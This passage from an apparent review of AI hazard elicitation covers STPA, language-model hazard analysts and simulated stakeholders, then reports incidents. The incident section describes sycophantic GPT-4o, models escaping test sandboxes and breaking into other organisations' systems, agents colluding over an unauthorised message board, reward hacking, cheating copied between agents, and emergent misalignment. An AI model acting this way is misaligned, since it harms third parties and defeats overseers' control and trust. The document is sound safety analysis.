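Another complaint is that consultation comes too late. *Queering the Audits* (2026) describes a workshop in which queer people assessed AI harms from their own experience, and places such community audits at the fifth stage of the AI lifecycle. An audit can't start until there is something to examine, and by then the developers have spent money and made choices they won't want to undo. Tantalaki and colleagues make the same point about assessments that rely on finished designs or reported incidents.

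Asking earlier also has a drawback, since people have less to react to. Kieslich and colleagues cite advice to start once people can discuss a technology meaningfully but its effects are still uncertain. That may be the best time for a single consultation. A team could also consult people about the work before there is a design, then about a prototype, and again after release.

Standards call for organisations to identify a wide range of stakeholders, but Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for involving them systematically remain limited or underused. They also list turning participation into concrete action as an open problem, which they class as a failure to implement something experts largely agree on. Some critics use "pluralism washing" to describe technical attempts to reflect many people's values without changing the balance of power.

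A developer can answer this complaint fairly easily by recording in the hazard log every hazard that participants name and what the team did about it. If the developer ignores an entry, that is a failure to act, as in the penicillin allergy case, and anyone who reads the log can see it.

The hardest objection to answer is that people can't describe harms from something they have never used. One participant in the survey by Mun and colleagues imagined an AI that would reduce mental illness among lonely people. Reddit users later described grief at losing their AI companions, a harm that is not among the survey's most common answers.

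People can't reliably predict how they will react to a product they haven't used, but much of what they know doesn't depend on having used it. A nurse who has never seen an AI system can still explain that parents give weights in pounds, that the scales are at the other end of the ward, and that nobody reweighs a sleeping child at night. Engineers need these facts about the hospital to write correct domain assumptions. The nurse probably can't tell them how carefully doctors will check the system's drafts after six months.

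Kieslich and colleagues aim to collect plausible futures that people can prepare for, and they don't regard their method as a way to predict the future. A developer therefore can't cite a scenario-writing exercise as evidence that it has foreseen the hazards of its product.

### Comparing foreseen harms with recorded ones

If consultation works, the hazards people name beforehand should resemble the harms that happen later. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this, by comparing published risks with news reports of AI incidents.

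To learn the developers' view, they collected 461,181 model cards, which are documents that describe AI models, from Hugging Face, a website where people share those models. The standard template for a card asks about the model's risks. Only 64,116 cards had a section on risks, and 52,983 of those still contained the unedited template. About 2 percent of all the cards described any risk, so sending developers a form may uncover few hazards.

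The researchers then sorted the developers' risks, 967 risks from an earlier version of the MIT repository, and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database into the same seven categories. The table combines the category for bias and toxic content with the one for technical failures.

| Type of harm | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, toxic content and technical failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
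| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups tend to overlook malicious use and misinformation. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15 percent of the incidents. The researchers suspect these harms are hard to foresee because they depend on unpredictable human behaviour.

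The figures show that developers gave malicious use little attention, but not that anyone failed to foresee it. A hazard has to appear on a list only once to have been foreseen, and about 164 of the 967 entries in the researchers' collection (17 percent) concerned malicious use. The difference between 17 and 22 percent could also come from how newspapers choose stories, since a deepfake scam is more newsworthy than a slow loss of jobs. Rao and colleagues accept that media coverage may bias the incident data, and they regard the researchers' interest in slower harms as justified.

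Broad wording also makes it hard to judge whether a hazard was foreseen. One developer listed the risk "outputs realistic faces" for a model that makes videos. Someone could count this as foreseeing the fake videos that criminals later used to cheat immigrants in Canada. But the phrase could also refer to dozens of other harms, and it doesn't indicate how to prevent this one.

The comparison shows how well experts' attention matches the news. It doesn't test whether a consultation about one product would have predicted that product's harms, because many of the incidents happened before developers wrote the model cards, and most involved different systems.

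None of these studies answers that question. A direct test would take one product, such as the prescription assistant. Before its release, researchers would ask several groups to list its hazards, and would store the dated lists. Over the next year or two, they would record the harms that occur without relying on those lists, for example by having pharmacists review a random sample of prescriptions. Someone who didn't know which group wrote which list would then match the hazards to the harms. Including a few randomly mixed groups would show whether nurses or patients find more hazards than a mixed group of the same size.

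Even in this test, a correct warning could look like a false alarm. If a nurse mentions the weights in pounds and the engineers fix the problem, no child gets the wrong dose, so there is no error to confirm her warning. The researchers could avoid this by withholding the lists from the engineers until the study ended, but no hospital should agree to that if a list contained a hazard that could kill a child.

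## Structured hazard analysis and language models applied to AI hazards

People asked an open question about hazards name the ones that come to mind. In a structured analysis, a team asks about every part of a system in turn, including parts nobody would have thought to mention. Several recent papers apply one such method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to AI. STPA grew out of Leveson's work on accidents in which every component worked as intended but the components interacted badly.

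### One control action, four ways to go wrong

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes the method in four stages. Analysts first list losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders won't accept, and the hazards that can lead to them. For the prescription assistant, an injured patient is a loss, and a dose too high for the patient's weight is a hazard.

Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. The assistant proposes a dose to the doctor, the doctor signs an order for the nurse, and the nurse gives the drug. The patient's weight, test results and reactions are passed back the other way. Each instruction is called a control action, and whoever or whatever gives it is called a controller.

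In the third stage the analysts take each control action and ask how it could cause a hazard in four ways. For the action "the assistant proposes a dose", the answers might be:

| How the action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't take it | The assistant proposes nothing for a patient who needs an antibiotic, and the doctor assumes that no drug is necessary |
| The controller takes it when it is unsafe | The assistant proposes 2.2 times the right dose because the weight is in pounds |
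| The timing or order is wrong | The assistant proposes a drug during a ward transfer, while the patient's drug list looks empty |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The assistant keeps renewing an antibiotic after the infection has cleared |

In the last stage, analysts ask why each of these would happen. A controller acts on its picture of the situation, so the analysts look for things that could make that picture wrong, such as missing or late information. They also look for reasons someone might not carry out a correct instruction. For the third row, they would ask when the drug list can be out of date, and they would find the answer in the hospital's IT manual.

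The risk of a weight being recorded in pounds is harder to identify. The method prompts someone to ask how a weight could be wrong, but only a person who knows the ward can answer.

STPA covers the case of the tired doctor, which the earlier check of five inputs missed. The doctor is a controller in the diagram, so the team has to consider what happens if the doctor signs an unsafe draft.

### Complete relative to a drawing

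If the diagram contains 12 control actions, there are 48 questions, and the team can show that it answered them all. But if the diagram leaves out the manager who decides how many nurses work at night, none of the questions is about staffing. This is another example of relative completeness, with the diagram as the model.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action. A language model must fill each slot with an unsafe action or a reason why none applies, so it can't skip any. However, the language model also draws the control structure from which the program creates the slots, so a controller or control action missing from that drawing gets no slot.

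Five language models used the tool to analyse an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. The most thorough model found an average of 183 unsafe control actions per system, and the briefest found 45. An engineer who saw only the shorter analysis would find no empty slots to suggest that anything was missing. Eight of one model's answers broke off partway, and the tool recorded them as "not applicable", although it also kept a log that an engineer could check.

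In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) expect that different human analysts given the same sources would also draw different control structures and list different hazards. They call their results "one defensible application of each method".

They applied three methods to a generic AI company that uses an AI agent to write its own code, and each method found something different. The first, a check of companies' published governance arrangements, found a named role with authority to expand a deployment but none with authority to restrict it, though companies may have one that they haven't disclosed. STPA found ways in which an order to stop the agent could come too late, for example because a warning was still in a queue.

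The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, examines how ordinary variations in people's work can add up. Applying it suggested that safeguards could weaken without any single failure, as staff grant exceptions, remove alarms that never seem to catch anything, and review more code in the same number of hours. Each decision is reasonable but reduces the margin of safety. An STPA team could list "the reviewer approves unsafe code" without seeing that this becomes more likely every month.

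### Whether STPA finds more than older methods

Supporters of STPA argue that older methods are designed to find the wrong kind of failure. FMEA, for example, starts from parts that break. Khlaaf (2023) points out in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that engineers developed it for hardware, where parts fail at random and at measurable rates, while software fails because of its design. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) add in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that many traditional methods don't allow for AI systems' ability to learn and change.

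This is a good reason to expect STPA to find different hazards, but not a measurement showing that it does. The argument is also weaker when STPA is compared with HAZOP, whose guide words resemble STPA's four questions. For example, "no dose" and "more dose" would lead to the first two rows of the table. The main difference is that STPA applies its questions to instructions between people and machines, while HAZOP traditionally applies its guide words to quantities in a process.

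Mylius cites one quantitative result, from a pilot at Google in which two engineers working part-time for five months used STPA to look for reliability problems. They found defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is a large benefit for so little work, but the company judged it in hindsight, and the figure doesn't show what the same engineers would have found in that time with FMEA or a good checklist. A fair comparison would give matched teams the same system and amount of time.

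### A second look at an AI safety argument

Mylius applied STPA to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might leak the company's code. He could compare his results with a safety case that other researchers had already sketched for this situation. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

He began with 18 hazards from an assumed threat model and pursued one of them, the agent sending sensitive data outside the company. To illustrate the method, he picked four of the unsafe control actions that could lead to this hazard and wrote a causal scenario for each.

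One of Mylius's scenarios concerned the order to shut the agent down. The team responsible could fail to give the order, give it unnecessarily, give it late, or keep the agent off for too long. For the late order, Mylius described a team that notices a leak but lets the agent finish because the project is urgent. One cause he listed was that security staff lack the authority to overrule research managers. In the other scenarios, a reset of the agent's memory fails and nobody checks, the agent persuades a human auditor to pass its work, or the agent misuses file storage that it has permission to use.

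Mylius concluded that dealing with such factors would strengthen the safety case. The additions are sensible, and some concern people and management, which Suokas and Pyy found that older methods covered worst. But the original sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so it's not surprising that a second analyst could add to it. Mylius also writes that other systematic methods might have produced similar results.

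He also judged for himself what the method had added. His supervisor, Benjamin Hilton, had co-written the original sketch, and several other people reviewed the work, but nobody compared his analysis blind with one made without STPA. The improvement could therefore have come from the method or from another person spending time on the problem. He recommends that AI companies pilot the method, compare its findings with those of their current techniques and record the cost, which would help settle the question.

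Mylius analysed one particular use of a model, as did Carlucci and colleagues. Khlaaf argues that limiting the analysis in this way is necessary, and proposes that developers define an "operational design domain", a description of the conditions in which the system should work properly. Makers of self-driving cars already do this, for example by naming the roads and weather a car can handle. Khlaaf writes that without such a description, the risk of a general-purpose model is intractable to assess because the model has so many possible applications.

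Barrett and colleagues give analysts AI-specific prompts about how AI could cause a loss of control at each point in a control structure. They developed the prompts for a simple arrangement and say they haven't fully addressed some cases, including systems with several AI agents and AI that modifies its own training. Analysts also have little experience with either kind of system.

### Language models as hazard analysts

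In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) say that developers rarely use FMEA or STPA on software with machine learning, partly because the work is slow and depends on experienced safety engineers. They propose that language models do some of this work while people oversee the critical steps.

The largest test of such assistance uses 3,000 hazard records from the car industry. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.5, different traffic situations in which a car has the same malfunction, producing driving force when it shouldn't. The models had to describe what could happen and who could get hurt, then rate the risk. The researchers compared the answers with those of certified safety engineers.

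The models were good at naming the people at risk, with most scores above 0.9 out of 1. Their accounts of the chain of events matched the engineers' accounts poorly, scoring about 0.2. On the final risk class, the best score was 0.26, and a handful of simple rules scored 0.17, which beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Among cases that needed special safety measures, asking the models to write out their reasoning first raised the share they rated as needing none from 15 to 41 percent.

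The score of 0.2 may be too low. In one published example, the model lost credit partly for not mentioning that the road ran downhill, but the printed scenario doesn't mention a slope. The test also can't show whether models discover hazards, because Wu and colleagues told them what had gone wrong with the car.

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) collects results from smaller trials. In one, 64 percent of a model's responses contained useful information. In another, which tested four models on HAZOP, 19 to 37 percent of the scenarios were valid. In a third, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 produced. These figures measure how much of the output was good but not recall, since a model could produce only valid hazards and still miss most of those that exist.

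Tetteh and colleagues came closer to measuring recall when they had their tool analyse its own design. They had already derived eight principles for governing such tools, including keeping a log of every request to the model. Two Claude models together produced all eight, while a weaker pair produced three. But the researchers had included the principles in the models' instructions, so this is poor evidence that the stronger models discovered them. The weaker pair produced more of the principles without them in its instructions, an average of 4.7 over three runs.

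### Simulated stakeholders

Other researchers use language models in place of a brainstorming group. Tools such as Farsight, AHA! and ExploreGen take a description of a planned AI system and suggest how it could cause harm. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) argue in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* that such tools tend to suggest plausible but generic risks, because each treats the language model as a single expert.

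Their alternative begins with five roles, such as developer, user and regulator. The model simulates each role and lists other people whom the system would affect or who could influence it, then does the same for the new roles. The simulated stakeholders form a network in which each one sees the risks its neighbours raised before adding its own. The program then ranks the risks, giving priority to stakeholders who connect otherwise separate groups. A simulated parent, for example, warned that users of a companion chatbot could come to rely on it and neglect real relationships.

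To test the method, Zhou and colleagues used 244 risks of companion chatbots that 45 AI practitioners had named in workshops. Five experts rated risks for novelty, and the researchers converted the ratings to a five-point scale.

| How the model generated risks | Novelty |
|---|---|
| One model acting as an expert | 2.32 |
| Several simulated stakeholders without a designed network | 2.98 |
| Best network, with only the five starting roles | 2.36 |
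| Best network, with 30 fixed roles | 3.12 |
| Best network, with roles that the model added itself | 3.48 |

Most of the improvement seems to have come from adding roles, because the same network with five roles did only slightly better than a single expert. Connecting the larger set of roles at random still gave 3.22. This is consistent with the argument for consulting people who know different things, although here one model supplied all the knowledge.

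"Novelty" also has a narrow meaning in this test. The researchers scored only risks that matched one from the workshops, so a risk that no practitioner had thought of couldn't raise the score. The simulations produced matches for only 108 of the practitioners' 244 risks (44 percent). Differences in wording may explain some of the other 136, but the figure doesn't support the idea that simulation can replace the workshop.

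Zhou and colleagues see the simulation as a way to prepare people, not replace them. They tested this with 40 young chatbot users in 11 teams. Five teams started from a list of risks written by practitioners, and six from a list of the same length generated by the simulation. The teams with the simulation's list named an average of 21.1 risks, against 15.6 for the others. Both groups averaged 5.2 immediate consequences per team, so the whole difference came from later consequences.

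This is encouraging, but 11 teams is a small sample, and a higher count doesn't mean the additional risks were real or important. The simulation's list was also more concrete. It included users who misunderstand advice about medication and take it incorrectly, while the practitioners' list had entries such as "Possibilities of scams". Specific prompts also helped in the elicitation experiments, so a well-edited list written by people might have worked equally well.

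### Many voices from one model

A team could use a language model to simulate 50 hospital stakeholders in an afternoon and find that the last 20 added nothing new. If the stakeholders were real people with different jobs, this would be fairly good evidence that the team had heard most of what they could offer. The evidence is much weaker when one model simulates them all, because every response draws on the same training.

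If the model would never mention certain hazards in any role, adding more roles won't uncover them. New roles soon contribute almost no new hazards, and estimates based on overlap between the roles' answers can't detect the missing ones, just as they can't detect hazards that human teams all overlook.

Chen and Fleming (2026) provide some evidence of this pattern in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*. They asked four models to list control components, such as sensors, in 100 patents for which they had reference answers. They asked each model up to four differently worded questions and merged the results. The last column shows the expected recall if every component were equally easy to find and each question missed components independently.

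| Questions merged | Actual recall | Expected recall if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| 2 | 87.8% | 88.1% |
| 3 | 90.7% | 95.9% |
| 4 | 92.1% | 98.6% |

The second question helped about as much as an independent one would, but the next two helped much less. Four questions missed about 8 percent of the components, more than five times the 1.4 percent expected if the questions were independent. Chen and Fleming attribute the plateau to the ambiguity of language, and some of the misses may come from disagreements about names. The models were older, such as GPT-4o. But the task was easier than finding hazards, because the components were in the document.

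Merging answers also added many wrong items, so only 17 percent of the list was correct after four questions. When the models voted on which items to keep, the correct share rose to 74 percent, but recall fell to 81 percent. A model asked to tidy a hazard log may therefore delete real hazards along with false ones.

Using models from different companies might help identify more hazards, though the models may miss the same ones if they were trained on similar text. Nearly all of them were probably trained on accounts of hospitals that confused pounds with kilograms, so a model could well suggest that hazard to a team that had interviewed only the day shift. But it couldn't take into account that the ward's scales are at the other end of the corridor unless somebody had written that down and given it to the model.

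A model's list can also affect the people who read it. Siddique argues that engineers who start from such a list will spend most of their time checking it, look mainly for similar hazards, and doubt their own ideas if the model didn't mention them. His paper is theoretical, and its figure of 60 to 70 percent of effort spent on checking is an estimate rather than a measurement. But his argument agrees with the experiments Leveson described, in which people treated an incomplete list as complete. The test with 11 teams doesn't contradict it, because every team started with some kind of list.

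Siddique's analysis favours having people and the model identify hazards separately before anyone combines the results. A nurse, a pharmacist and an engineer would each write down the hazards they foresee before seeing the model's. This takes longer than reviewing a finished list, but it lets the hospital count how many of the staff's hazards the model missed.

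## Incidents and late discoveries with language models and AI agents

A list of hazards written before release doesn't show which ones will later hurt someone. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of several failures in their AI systems, including what their staff discussed, tested and noticed beforehand. These accounts help readers judge whether a hazard was on a list, whether anyone knew of it, and whether engineers could have worked it out. Both companies wrote with hindsight and had reputations to protect, but they admitted things that outsiders could hardly have found out.

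### A flattering update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update four days later. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

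Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reports that its staff had discussed the risk for a while. Its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. But no test before launch measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users, while tests for hallucination and deception served mainly to track progress.

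OpenAI therefore had the requirement in writing but hadn't turned it into a test that could block a release.

Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't mention sycophancy by name. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company weighed the testers' unease against the good results and released the update, a decision it now calls wrong.

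The users' approval helped to justify the release, but it was poor evidence about sycophancy, because people tend to like flattery and would probably rate a more flattering model higher. OpenAI had also used similar feedback, in the form of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, to train the update, and believes that this helped to weaken the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the sycophancy together. Five changes can form 26 combinations of two or more, and testing each change separately examines none of them. But OpenAI also tested the finished combination, and the results generally looked good, so the lack of a test for sycophancy probably mattered more than the number of combinations.

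This case resembles the penicillin allergy, where the hazard was in the log and the company released the assistant anyway. It differs in that an assumption about how people used the product had gone out of date while the product was in use, as Lehman's argument would predict. OpenAI writes that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process.

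### Test environments with a way out

In July 2026 both companies disclosed more serious failures. Each had been testing how well its models could attack computer systems, in environments that were supposed to be isolated from the internet. In both cases, models broke into real systems belonging to other organisations.

Anthropic looked through 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had done this, affecting three organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the model in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access. In fact, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that provided the test environment had left the connection open, and neither of them knew.

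The decision to run the models without their usual safeguards relied on the domain assumption that the test had no internet access. An engineer could have found this hazard without predicting any strange behaviour, by asking what would happen if the assumption was wrong or by checking the connection. Anthropic includes such a check among the measures that could have prevented the incidents, so the hazard was derivable but was missed.

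A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic advised outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The first sentence is a requirement on the model and still applies if someone leaves the connection open. The second is a domain assumption, and a model that accepts it as true has some reason to mistake a real company for part of the exercise.

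Anthropic identifies two main failings in the models' behaviour. The models may have explained away evidence that the systems were real, and they were willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The company had already described both failings in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. In April, Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) had covered a system card describing how a model left a closed test environment after researchers told it to try.

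Anthropic had also spent the spring improving its security, and had temporarily reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It writes that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those that outside companies ran. An analyst who diagrams a product can easily leave out the place where people test it.

Checking a few records would probably not have revealed the problem. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. A random sample of 5,000 of the 141,006 runs would have included at least one of the six about one time in five. There may also have been more than three incidents. 0dev's *Anthropic Discloses Fourth Incident of Unsanctioned Claude Access to Live Systems* reports another from January 2026, though this is a weak source.

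OpenAI's models got around the controls that isolated them, communicated with each other without permission, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had tested the isolation, but the models escaped through software flaws that nobody had known about. Those particular flaws are the closest thing in this case to an unknowable hazard, although security engineers know that software contains undiscovered flaws.

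OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that people did know about several other causes. One was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. The agents were trying to cheat on the test by finding the answers elsewhere, and OpenAI points to an example of reward hacking from a decade earlier.

In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. Agents' activity caused an outage in early July, but the leaders who handled it didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed within days. This part of the failure resembles the cases of the night nurses and the weights in pounds, because the information existed but didn't reach the people who needed it.

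The tests also included tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Anyone with the earlier results could have asked what a very persistent agent would do with a task it couldn't solve.

OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the investigation.

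The most novel behaviour was cooperation between agents that were supposed to work separately. OpenAI believes it came from training in which agents were allowed to work together. Nothing in its account suggests anyone predicted the cooperation, but the behaviour was known after the May observation.

Other incidents from the same summer had different immediate causes. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions a separate case in which a pre-release OpenAI model left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Anthropic describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions. A requirement to seal the environment would not have helped in that test, because the model had internet access on purpose.

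### A training effect that researchers didn't expect

The causes of these incidents were mostly familiar, so emergent misalignment is a better candidate for a hazard that nobody had foreseen. Owain Evans, whose team discovered it, describes the first experiment in the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. The researchers trained GPT-4o further on examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. Afterwards the model also gave malicious advice, deceived people and praised Nazis in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

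The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the security holes from the training examples. It mostly disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a computer security class. The context in which the assistant writes insecure code seems to matter, since the code alone doesn't explain the effect.

Evans knows of no theory that predicted emergent misalignment. Before publishing, his team surveyed researchers who hadn't seen the result and found that they didn't expect it. Once the paper was out, people on Twitter said the result was obvious, as *On Emergent Misalignment* recounts. The survey was small, but it is unusually good protection against hindsight bias because the team did it before the result was public. Predicting the result of an experiment is also easier than listing hazards with no prompt, so an open consultation would probably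 have been no better at anticipating this one.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is nevertheless predictable. They used the model's internal activity before the harmful training to measure how far each of 822 prompts was from the training examples. After the training, closer prompts tended to produce more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that closer prompts always produced more harmful answers. For models without the harmful training, it was only −0.07.

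The published correlation may be stronger than a developer would see in practice, because the researchers averaged the answers over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer of the model where the measure worked best, although many other layers showed the same pattern. A developer would also need to suspect misalignment before using the method to predict where it will appear. In 2024, a developer could have made these measurements but had no particular reason to.

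The effect also depends on details that few people would think to specify. When Li, Dai and colleagues kept the content of the training examples but changed their format, for example from advice to code, the effect fell by an average of 52.5 percent. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that differences in response length largely explained why models seemed to recover after a few good examples. A team could test one version of its training data, find nothing wrong, and run into the problem with the next.

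Emergent misalignment doesn't fit neatly into the four classes of miss. As far as anyone can tell, nobody knew about it, and experts didn't infer it from what they did know. But it could be discovered before use, because an experiment revealed it without harming any user. Interviews can't reveal a fact that nobody knows, so for hazards like this one, elicitation would have to include experiments on the model.

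Once the emergent misalignment result was public, related hazards became easier to infer. Evans describes the later discovery that some of Anthropic's "helpful-only" models were partly misaligned. Developers train such models to answer every request, including harmful ones, so that they can measure dangerous abilities. Anthropic hadn't intended the misalignment, and staff were using the models without knowing about it. An engineer who had read about emergent misalignment could have suspected that training a model to help with harmful requests would have wider effects.

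Anthropic has since tested a similar idea by deliberately training a model on 80 of its real training tasks on which models could cheat. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, while the company's public models misbehaved less. Anthropic suspects that flaws in training tasks contributed to its July incidents. It also admits that human reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings about flawed tasks as false alarms, which is another case of a listed hazard that nobody acted on.

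### Cheating that spreads between agents

Developers usually look for reward hacking by testing one agent at a time. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents also pick it up from each other. He ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem and a set of tests for its code, one of which was faulty. Honest agents either submitted correct code, which the faulty test would reject, or reported the fault. Cheating agents wrote code just to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

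Seven percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Other agents could open a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those who saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. A company that tested each agent only on its own would have concluded that about 7 percent cheat.

Some agents cheated without a bad example to follow. In teams, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which told agents that the system accepts any code that passes the tests they can see. When single agents got that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents with an empty record who did not get it, 4 of 68 cheated. The sentence only describes how the system works, and few people would probably name it as a hazard in an interview.

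An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better than review. In one experiment with a single cheater, the number of agents who cheated fell from 61 of 80 with no warning to 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But when the record already showed an accepted cheat, 82 percent still cheated after a warning.

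The size of these effects in real use is unknown. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. The results still show that an agent that passes a test alone can fail it when other agents are present.

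Existing evidence made this hazard at least partly predictable. Psychologists had long known that people break rules more readily after seeing others do so with approval, and Vaid used that research to predict that an accepted cheat would spread. Earlier studies had found that reward hacking can pass between agents, and OpenAI had already said that the Hugging Face incident happened partly because agents adopted goals from one another. But no one could have learned from theory alone how little protection a rejection gives, or that one sentence about acceptance could have such an effect.

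### Unnamed, too vague, or released anyway

The table gives the closest class of miss for the main hazards in these cases. A test counts as a kind of use if the model could affect the outside world.

| Hazard | What people had already named | What was missing | Closest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT flatters its users | Sycophancy, in staff discussions and the Model Spec | A test that could stop the launch | Listed but not acted on |
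| Anthropic's test environment is connected to the internet | Reckless behaviour by models, in system cards | A check of the connection | Derivable but not derived |
| OpenAI's agents share messages and reach the internet | Both, by an internal team in May | A warning to those leading the July response | Known to someone but not recorded where it mattered |
| Agents attack other systems when a task is impossible | Cheating on tests | A safe way to give up | Derivable but not derived |
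| Narrow training makes a model broadly malicious | Nothing close, as far as anyone has shown | The experiment | None fits well |
| Agents copy each other's cheating | Cheating by single agents, and some copying | Tests with a shared record | Partly derivable |

Only emergent misalignment looks like a hazard that nobody had named beforehand. If Evans's survey is representative, interviewing more researchers wouldn't have helped identify it.

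More consultation wouldn't have helped with the flattering update either. OpenAI had already identified sycophancy as a hazard, and its expert testers had sensed something was wrong, but asking users swayed the company toward releasing the update. It could have prevented the release by measuring sycophancy or by giving more weight to the testers' doubts, and it has since promised to do both.

Some hazards fall between these extremes because people had named them, but too broadly to test. The EU's code of practice and OpenAI's governance framework both cover loss of control and cyberattacks, and the Hugging Face incident arguably fits both headings. But neither heading would have led an engineer to check whether a test was solvable. Developers' own lists of risks can be even vaguer. Rao and colleagues found model cards with entries such as "makes mistakes" and "generates confusion".

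Measurements can have the same problem. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that two models with the same overall rate of misaligned answers can be misaligned in entirely different ways, and introduces a benchmark that separates eight behaviours. If a company requires that fewer than 1 percent of a model's answers be misaligned, a model that occasionally insults people could pass, and so could one that occasionally sabotages their code.

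Broad entries also make it easy to argue about blame. A critic can find an entry that covers the incident and conclude that the company knew, and the company can reply that nobody foresaw the exact events. It's more useful to ask whether the entry would have led a competent tester to run a check that the system would have failed. "The model should not be sycophantic" probably would have, because a tester can give a model bad ideas and count how often it praises them. "Loss of control" would not have led to such a check, at least without a lot more analysis.

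### Whether recorded incidents fit the earlier lists

For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) collected 499 public reports of incidents with AI that generates text, images, audio or video. They compared the incidents with earlier lists of harms and added to the lists whenever an incident didn't fit.

The final list had 41 types of harm, only one of which was missing from the literature reviewed. That type, "overburdening ecosystems", covers cases such as magazines that closed their submission pages because AI-written stories had overwhelmed the editors. At this level of detail, earlier researchers had named about 98 percent of the types of harm, which is not the same as 98 percent of incidents.

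The figure is less impressive than it sounds. One of the earlier lists had been tested on publicly reported incidents, so it was likely to fit similar ones. A list of harms also describes outcomes, which are easier to predict than how they come about.

The list of causes needed many more additions. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues started from a taxonomy of engineering failures but found that many incidents came from how people used the systems, so they had to add several causes of this kind. One was malicious use, which played a part in 198 of the 499 incidents. Engineers usually need to know the cause of a harm to prevent it, so the gaps in this list matter more to them.

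The researchers attributed only six incidents to "unanticipated use", meaning that the developer had failed to anticipate a plausible use of the system. This doesn't show that developers anticipated the uses in the other 493. News reports seldom reveal what a developer expected, and the definition excludes uses that nobody could plausibly have foreseen.

How well incidents fit a list depends heavily on how broad its categories are. In one incident in the comparison by Rao and colleagues, a warehouse robot burst a can of bear spray and injured workers. The incident goes under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", but that category is so broad that almost any malfunction would fit it, and nobody would learn from it to keep robots away from pressurised cans.

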